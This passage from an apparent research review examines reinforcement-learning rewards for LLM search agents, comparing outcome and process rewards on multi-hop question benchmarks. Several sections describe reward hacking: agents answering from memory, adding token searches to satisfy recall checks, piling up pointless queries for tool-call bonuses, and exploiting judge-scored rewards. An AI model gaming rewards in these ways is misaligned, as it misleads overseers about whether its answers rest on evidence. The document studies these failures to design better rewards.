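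The two experiments suggest that better questions raise BrowseComp scores by about 3 to 7 points, a useful gain but only a small part of the differences between agents. OpenSeeker's agent, like FORT-Searcher, started from a Qwen3-30B-A3B model and learned by imitation, but it scored 29.5, which is 26.4 points below FORT-Searcher's score without restarts. Most of that gap probably came from the teacher, the amount of training or the longer runs.

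These experiments also don't show how FORT questions would work with an outcome reward, because an agent that imitates good searches has little chance to discover shortcuts of its own. The team left reinforcement learning for future work and didn't measure how many of the trained agents' correct answers came from faulty searches.

### Training in a fictional world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to test question design. They generated a world of 1,000 fictional people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and a short article about each person. A program wrote questions of up to seven hops, such as "Who is the friend of Alice's parent?", and computed the answers. No model could have learned these facts before training began.

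The team used GRPO to train small models on about 55,000 questions from the fictional world, with a reward for the final answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The real questions worked better for tests based on the same edition of Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 F1 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training in the fictional world.

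Another pair of tests shows how much the agents relied on memory. SynthWorlds has one set of questions about real people, places and things, and a second set with the same structure but invented names. An agent that relies on memory should do worse on the second. The table gives F1 scores from one training run for each trained model.

| Model | Training | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
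|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Real questions | 37.6 | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fictional world | 35.9 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Real questions | 43.2 | 33.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fictional world | 40.3 | 41.8 | −1.5 |

The two kinds of training produced similar scores with real names, but training on the fictional world gave scores 8 to 10 points higher with invented names. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of training questions affects how well an agent searches when it can't remember the answer.

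The models trained on real questions still learned to search, since their scores with invented names more than doubled. The absolute difference between their scores with real and invented names grew, but for the smaller model the ratio fell from about 1.8 to 1.5. Some of the benefit of the fictional world may also come from its longer chains, since Natural Questions and HotpotQA give no practice with seven hops.

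The result doesn't hold for every model. Averaged over two training runs, the difference for Phi-4-mini rose from 7.0 points before training in the fictional world to 8.4 after. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell only from 4.8 to 3.8.

Questions that can't be answered from memory can still have shortcuts. Kabra and colleagues tried to make questions harder by adding up to three descriptions to a chain, such as "whose hobby is reading". Agents trained on these questions did worse on real ones. Training with an outcome reward had taught them to paste the whole question into the search engine instead of working through the chain, since an unusual job or hobby was often enough to bring up the right article.

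## Can the reward check the search as well as the answer?

Developers can also keep the questions and change the reward. A process reward scores the steps of the search, either alone or together with the answer.

The eight bonobo attempts can be used to test such rewards. Two agents completed the search and answered correctly, two answered correctly from memory, two found both pages but answered "bonobo", and two guessed "okapi". An outcome reward gives the first four attempts the same advantage, +1. A better reward would score the complete searches higher than the answers from memory.

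### Rewarding the right page

The simplest check is whether the reference answer appears in the text the agent retrieved, regardless of what the agent answers. DeSA, the training method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, uses this check in the first of its two stages, where the recall reward is 1 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise. The second stage continues training the resulting model with exact match as the only reward.

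In the bonobo group, the first stage corrects both mistakes of the outcome reward. The agents that answered from memory retrieved nothing that mentions pygmy chimpanzees, so their advantage is −1. The agents that found both pages but gave the wrong name get +1. In the second stage, however, an answer from memory gets full reward again, so DeSA depends on agents keeping the search habits they learned in the first stage.

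They seem to survive. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent. As in the team's analysis of search behaviour, "deficient" means no search, a repeated query or a malformed one.

| | Outcome reward only | DeSA, after first stage | DeSA, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient trajectories | 23.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
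| Exact match | 36.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

The last two columns also support outcome rewards. During the second stage, which rewarded only answers, deficient trajectories halved and recall kept rising. An outcome reward can evidently improve searching in a model that already searches fairly well.

DeSA raised the unweighted average exact match across the seven test sets from 33.6 to 36.3 for the smaller model and from 39.6 to 41.8 for the larger one. The smaller model gained 11.5 points on Bamboogle, a small test set, but lost 2.2 on Natural Questions.

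The recall reward does not depend on how well the agent answers. When the team extended the first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept improving. Models that moved to the second stage after this drop needed much more training to recover.

One remedy is to base half the reward on recall and half on exact match. The bonobo group then gets +1.41 for complete searches, 0 for answers from memory, 0 for "bonobo" and −1.41 for "okapi", which looks better than either reward alone. In the team's experiment, this mixture averaged 35.0, above outcome-only training but below DeSA, the two-stage method. Subtracting 0.2 for repeated or invalid queries in the first stage lowered DeSA's average to 34.7.

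Recall is also a weak test of support. The single-hop shortcut passes it, and so does a search that returns an irrelevant page containing the answer.

### Grading only the right answers

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, make the answer a condition for any reward and then grade the search:

reward = correctness × search score.

Correctness is 0 or 1, and the search score lies between 0 and 1. An agent gains nothing from a good search that ends in a wrong answer, which rules out the kind of collapse seen in DeSA's first stage.

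HaPRL's agents search images rather than text, cropping and zooming to answer questions about small details. The main worry is therefore that an agent looks in the wrong place and guesses correctly. For 1,104 questions, the team recorded how a person moved the mouse while searching the same image, and condensed the recording into a written trace. A model that can read images compares the agent's search with this trace on five criteria, including whether the agent saw enough to support its answer. The agent never sees the trace. For multi-hop questions, the nearest equivalent to the trace would be a list of gold documents.

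Suppose a judge of this kind gives the complete bonobo searches 1 and the answers from memory 0.3. The mean reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation 0.41, so the advantages are

- complete search: (1 − 0.325) / 0.41 ≈ +1.65
- answer from memory: (0.3 − 0.325) / 0.41 ≈ −0.06
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.325) / 0.41 ≈ −0.80.

Two complete searches and two that ended in "bonobo" start with the sensible first query, so its advantages now add up to +1.71, while those of the pasted-in question add up to −1.71. Both sums were zero under the outcome reward.

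This result depends on a strict judge. In this group, an answer from memory gets a positive advantage if its search score exceeds one-third. That could easily happen if the judge also gives credit for well-formed queries and concise reasoning, as HaPRL's does.

A more serious problem arises when no agent in the group completes the search. Suppose two agents answer from memory, with rewards of 0.3, and six answer wrongly. The two remembered answers get an advantage of +1.73, the same as under an outcome reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and this cancels the penalty for answering from memory. Without that division, their advantage would be 0.225, compared with 0.75 under an outcome reward. So the penalty disappears on the questions whose evidence the agent can't find, such as those with missing documents.

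On the other hand, the method provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is right. If one agent completes the search and seven answer from memory, the complete search gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. With an outcome reward, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards on four models and six test sets, and HaPRL had the higher accuracy in all 24 combinations. Its average relative lead ranged from 5.8% to 30.3%. The largest lead was over a weak baseline. Outcome-only training had left that model at 34.0%, below the 40.1% it scored before the team taught it to use the cropping tool.

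They also report that, on their hardest test set, outcome-only training raised accuracy by 28.6% while the judged search quality of correct answers fell by 8.4%. This comes close to showing directly that right answers came from worse searches, but the correct answers before and after training cover different questions. If training enabled the agent to answer some harder questions, on which good searches are rarer, average quality could fall without any search getting worse. Across all six test sets, outcome-only training left search quality almost unchanged (82.0 before, 82.1 after), while HaPRL raised it to 84.8.

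Like DeSA, HaPRL worked well as preparation for outcome-only training, which added 6.13 points after early training with the process reward and 0.91 points without it.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

A grade for the whole trajectory can't separate a good query from a bad one within it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, therefore reward each search by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer:

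gain at step t = log P(answer | everything up to step t) − log P(answer | everything up to step t − 1).

The program averages the log probability of the correct answer over the answer's tokens. To measure it, the program adds a sentence stating that there is now enough information, followed by the correct answer, and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. IGPO normalises these gains and the outcome rewards separately within the group. It then credits each step with its own gain plus all later rewards, which may be discounted.

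Suppose the model half remembers the bonobo fact, so before any search it gives "pygmy chimpanzee" an average probability of 0.2 per token. The reserve's page raises this to 0.3 and the bonobo page to 0.9, while the useless pages leave it at 0.2. With no discount, the steps get the following credit.

| Attempt | First query | Second query | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1 |
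| Answer from memory | −0.1 | none | +1 |
| Found both pages, answered "bonobo" | +0.1 | +0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong guess, "okapi" | −2.1 | none | −1 |

This is much closer to what a teacher would want. The good queries get positive credit even when the answer is wrong. The useless query before a remembered answer gets slightly negative credit, but answering from memory still gets +1.

An agent can also earn a gain without finding anything, because "everything up to step t" includes the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the agent writes that the reserve protects bonobos, once known as pygmy chimpanzees, and then sends another useless query. The probability of the right answer jumps, and IGPO credits that step with the increase.

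Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, object that a model's probability for an answer may not match what it would actually write. They stop after each search instead, have the same model answer the question from what it has so far, and score that answer. If s_t is the score after t searches, the reward for search t is

α(s_t − s_(t−1)),

where α sets the weight of the process reward. The score s_0 comes from the question alone. The final answer earns the usual outcome reward.

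If the model already answers "pygmy chimpanzee" from the question alone, then s_0 is 1 and no search can raise the score. The remembered answer and the complete search both get 0 for the search and 1 for the answer. OASES gives the complete search a higher reward only when the model fails without evidence. The step rewards add up to α(s_T − s_0), where T is the number of searches, so a detour that lowers the score and then restores it adds nothing to the total.

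OASES also trains the model on its intermediate answers, so that the scoring keeps up with the agent as it changes. One of these answers comes from the question alone, and the model gets a reward if that answer is right, so OASES trains the model to answer from memory as well as to search. Zhang and colleagues report better results than strong reinforcement-learning baselines on five multi-hop datasets, but the improvement could come from either skill.

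### Comparing the answer with the evidence

None of these rewards asks whether the retrieved text supports what the agent wrote. Zhou and colleagues, whose three measures of faithful reasoning came up earlier, turned two of them into a reward in a method called VERITAS:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × use of results + 0.02 × support for answer.

"Use of results" is a judgment of whether the reasoning after a search properly uses what the search returned. "Support for answer" checks only whether the answer's text appears in the last piece of reasoning. The team left out the third measure, whether queries follow from the reasoning, because most of the agents they tested already scored well on it.

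Using a large model to judge every attempt in training would be too slow and expensive. The team instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used most of them to train a smaller model to reproduce its labels. The smaller model's labels matched those of one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 test cases.

An agent that answers the bonobo question from memory should fail the first check and pass the second, earning a reward of 1.02. A complete search earns only slightly more, 1.07, and the team found that weights above 0.05 lowered accuracy.

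*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence much more weight. Its agent must list the facts it found before it answers. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, answers the question from that list, and the reward adds that model's F1 score to the agent's own. But the reward doesn't compare the list with the retrieved documents. An agent that remembers where bonobos live and what people once called them can list both facts as evidence and get as much reward as one that looked them up.

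Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a judge to decide which searches deserve credit. A search counts as contributing if it returned new, relevant evidence and the reasoning was sound. In a successful trajectory, contributing searches get more of the advantage than the others. In a failed one, all searches share it equally, since a sensible query may have failed only because the corpus lacked the page.

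The judge agreed with people on 95% of 97 searches, but contribution weighting only moves credit around within a trajectory. It would help with an agent that made one good query and three pointless ones. If no search contributed, however, the formula gives them all equal weight, so the useless query before a remembered answer keeps its full +1.

The table shows the advantage each reward would give in the bonobo group if the judges were accurate and every reward were used with GRPO. Zhou and colleagues actually trained with a different algorithm.

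| Reward | Complete search | From memory | "Bonobo" | "Okapi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Recall only (DeSA's first stage) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correctness × search score (HaPRL) | +1.65 | −0.06 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| VERITAS | +1.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| R-Search | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Contribution weighting | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the recall reward and HaPRL's product have much effect on answers from memory. R-Search does reduce the penalty on agents that found the evidence but misread the question.

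VERITAS had some effect despite its small weights. With the reward for using results, average exact match over seven datasets rose from 43.1 to 44.7, and three repeat runs gave nearly the same accuracy. The average score for using results rose from 0.61 to 0.70. However, the same model produced these scores and the training reward, so part of the increase may come from the agent learning to do what that model scores highly.

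Zhou and colleagues also scored the agents from DeSA. On HotpotQA, the larger DeSA agent properly used the results in 16.0% of cases, compared with 56.4% for Search-R1. The two agents started from different versions of the model, but rewarding an agent for finding the right text doesn't teach it to explain how the text supports its answer.

### How agents get around the checks

An agent that remembers the answer can satisfy a recall reward with one extra query. For example, it can search for "pygmy chimpanzee" and get the bonobo page, which raises its recall score from 0 to 1. IGPO would probably credit the same query, since a page that names the answer makes the answer more probable. A judge that checks only for new, relevant evidence might accept it too.

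An agent that checks both hops of a remembered answer deserves the reward, but an agent that checks only the last hop gets the same recall reward.

A judge can also accept a plausible account of a faulty search, like the one the Bruno Mars agent gave in Sang and colleagues' audit. Making the reward depend on the answer as well would have denied that agent the reward, because its answer was wrong. But when a faulty search ends in the right answer, only the judge can catch it.

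Zhou and colleagues concluded that their model learned to exploit the reward for using results when they applied it from the start of training. The score for that reward rose to 0.77, higher than in their final method, but exact match fell from 44.7 to 43.3. They now reward only answers for one epoch (a full pass through the data), then phase in the other reward over half an epoch.

The same numbers can also be read more favorably. An agent that stops relying on its memory will lose some right answers, so its exact-match score should fall even if its searches have improved. The score of 43.3 is also no worse than ordinary Search-R1's 43.1. To tell the two readings apart, somebody would have to read the trajectories or have an independent judge score them.

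DeSA introduces the search reward before the answer reward, and VERITAS does the reverse. Both found that using the two rewards together from the start worked less well.

Rewards for effort are easier to exploit. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, pay a bonus for each use of a tool, such as a search, because their search engine often needs several differently worded queries. Recognising that an unconditional bonus could encourage pointless searches, they multiply it by the reward for the answer:

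bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward.

A fully correct answer earns 0.9 before the bonus. An agent that remembers the answer and searches once gets 0.9045. The complete bonobo search, with two queries, gets 0.909, but an agent that remembers the answer and searches 30 times gets 1.035, even if it ignores all the results. A penalty for repetition means the pointless queries would have to vary. The trained agent wrote less text per question than the original model, so the length of its output shows no sign of padding.

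In PiCA, Liu and colleagues take the opposite approach to the same problem by penalizing later searches, because they warn that simply adding up rewards for useful steps may lead to reward hacking. The penalty discourages searches made only to earn reward, but it also makes answering from memory relatively more attractive.

### Does an outcome reward do just as well?

The teams that invented most of these methods reported favourable results for them. Zhao and colleagues, who carried out the audit of missing documents, had no method of their own to promote. They trained agents with an outcome reward and with three step-level methods, using the same data, corrected corpus and software.

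IGPO was one of the three. GiGPO compares steps from different attempts that began in similar situations, and Tree-GRPO branches a search partway through and compares the branches. The table gives the average exact-match percentage over five datasets. "Hermes" and "Search-R1" are two formats for calling the search engine.

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
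| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |
| Average | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

The outcome reward came first in three of the five settings, third in one and last in one. Two of those wins were by less than a point, and its average is the same as GiGPO's. Step-level credit therefore brought no reliable gain, and IGPO seriously hurt performance in two settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that weaker models' probabilities are too noisy to show whether a search has helped.

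The paper that introduced IGPO reported consistent gains over strong baselines, so this is a substantial disagreement. It's also a good reason to distrust any process reward that only its developers have tested.

The step-level methods changed how the agents searched, often for the worse. The table gives the team's full results for Qwen3-8B, comparing queries from trained agents with queries from the untrained model. All values are percentages except the number of searches.

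| Method | Supporting documents found per query: trained | Untrained | Results already seen: trained | Untrained | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.23 | 41.73 | 4.20 | 7.87 | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 49.58 | 40.00 | 10.48 | 7.64 | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.09 | 43.62 | 40.15 | 36.02 | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.76 | 42.55 | 26.51 | 8.66 | 2.05 |

Recall fell from 41.73% to 37.23% under outcome-only training, which is the strongest evidence in the comparison that an outcome reward fails to improve the search. But the untrained model was explicitly instructed to write the next query from the information collected so far, which may have raised its recall.

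GiGPO was the only method that clearly improved the queries, by almost ten points, but its agent also stopped searching sooner. Zhao and colleagues attribute the early stopping to GiGPO's discounting, which gives less credit to steps further from the end. With a discount of 0.95, the first query of the complete bonobo search, two steps before the answer, gets 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The pasted-in question gets 0.95 because it comes only one step before a remembered answer. In this example, the step-level method favours the faulty search more than a plain outcome reward would.

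IGPO had the opposite effect. Its agent averaged three of the four permitted searches, and 40% of its results repeated earlier ones. When the final answer is wrong, the gains from individual searches dominate the update, so the agent learns to keep searching. This did not hurt accuracy on these questions, where IGPO's agent had the highest exact match of the four agents, at 66.1%, compared with 64.0% for the outcome reward.

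The comparison doesn't show how DeSA, HaPRL or VERITAS would have done, because GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO don't check whether retrieved text supports the answer. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO base the credit for each step on final answers, and IGPO bases it on the probability of the correct answer. The team also used only local copies of Wikipedia, because paying for web searches in about 100 training runs would have been too expensive.

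### Why exact match can miss a better search

A sounder search doesn't raise exact match on a question the agent was already getting right. Suppose an agent answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, 35 with evidence and 10 from memory. After training with a process reward, it finds evidence for 8 of those 10 and leaves the other 2 unanswered. Its exact match falls from 45 to 43, although the number of correct answers supported by evidence rises from 35 to 43.

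On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, an agent trained with a useless search engine still earned at least half the score of one trained with a good engine, so many correct answers could come from faulty searches. Zhao and colleagues note that agents can almost always resolve such questions within eight searches, so these tests can show little benefit from searching further.

In the VERITAS results, better use of search results is only loosely connected to higher accuracy. On Natural Questions, the score for using results rose by 17 points and exact match by 0.4. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score for using results rose by only 0.5 points and exact match by 4.2. If better use of evidence were the main reason for the higher accuracy, the largest gains in both should have occurred on the same dataset. Similarly, Kabra and colleagues' training in a fictional world showed its advantage only on questions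 with invented names.

Tests that leave less room for memory haven't yet revealed a large benefit from process rewards. One such test of contribution weighting used 400 questions that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had answered wrongly. These questions were chosen because models often pass the standard tests without relying on search, and the agents were also told to use no remembered facts beyond common sense. With Qwen3-8B, contribution weighting scored 31.4% and the same algorithm with only an outcome reward scored 29.9%, a difference of six questions. Two other methods with process rewards scored 28.8% and 29.2%, slightly below both outcome-only agents in the test.
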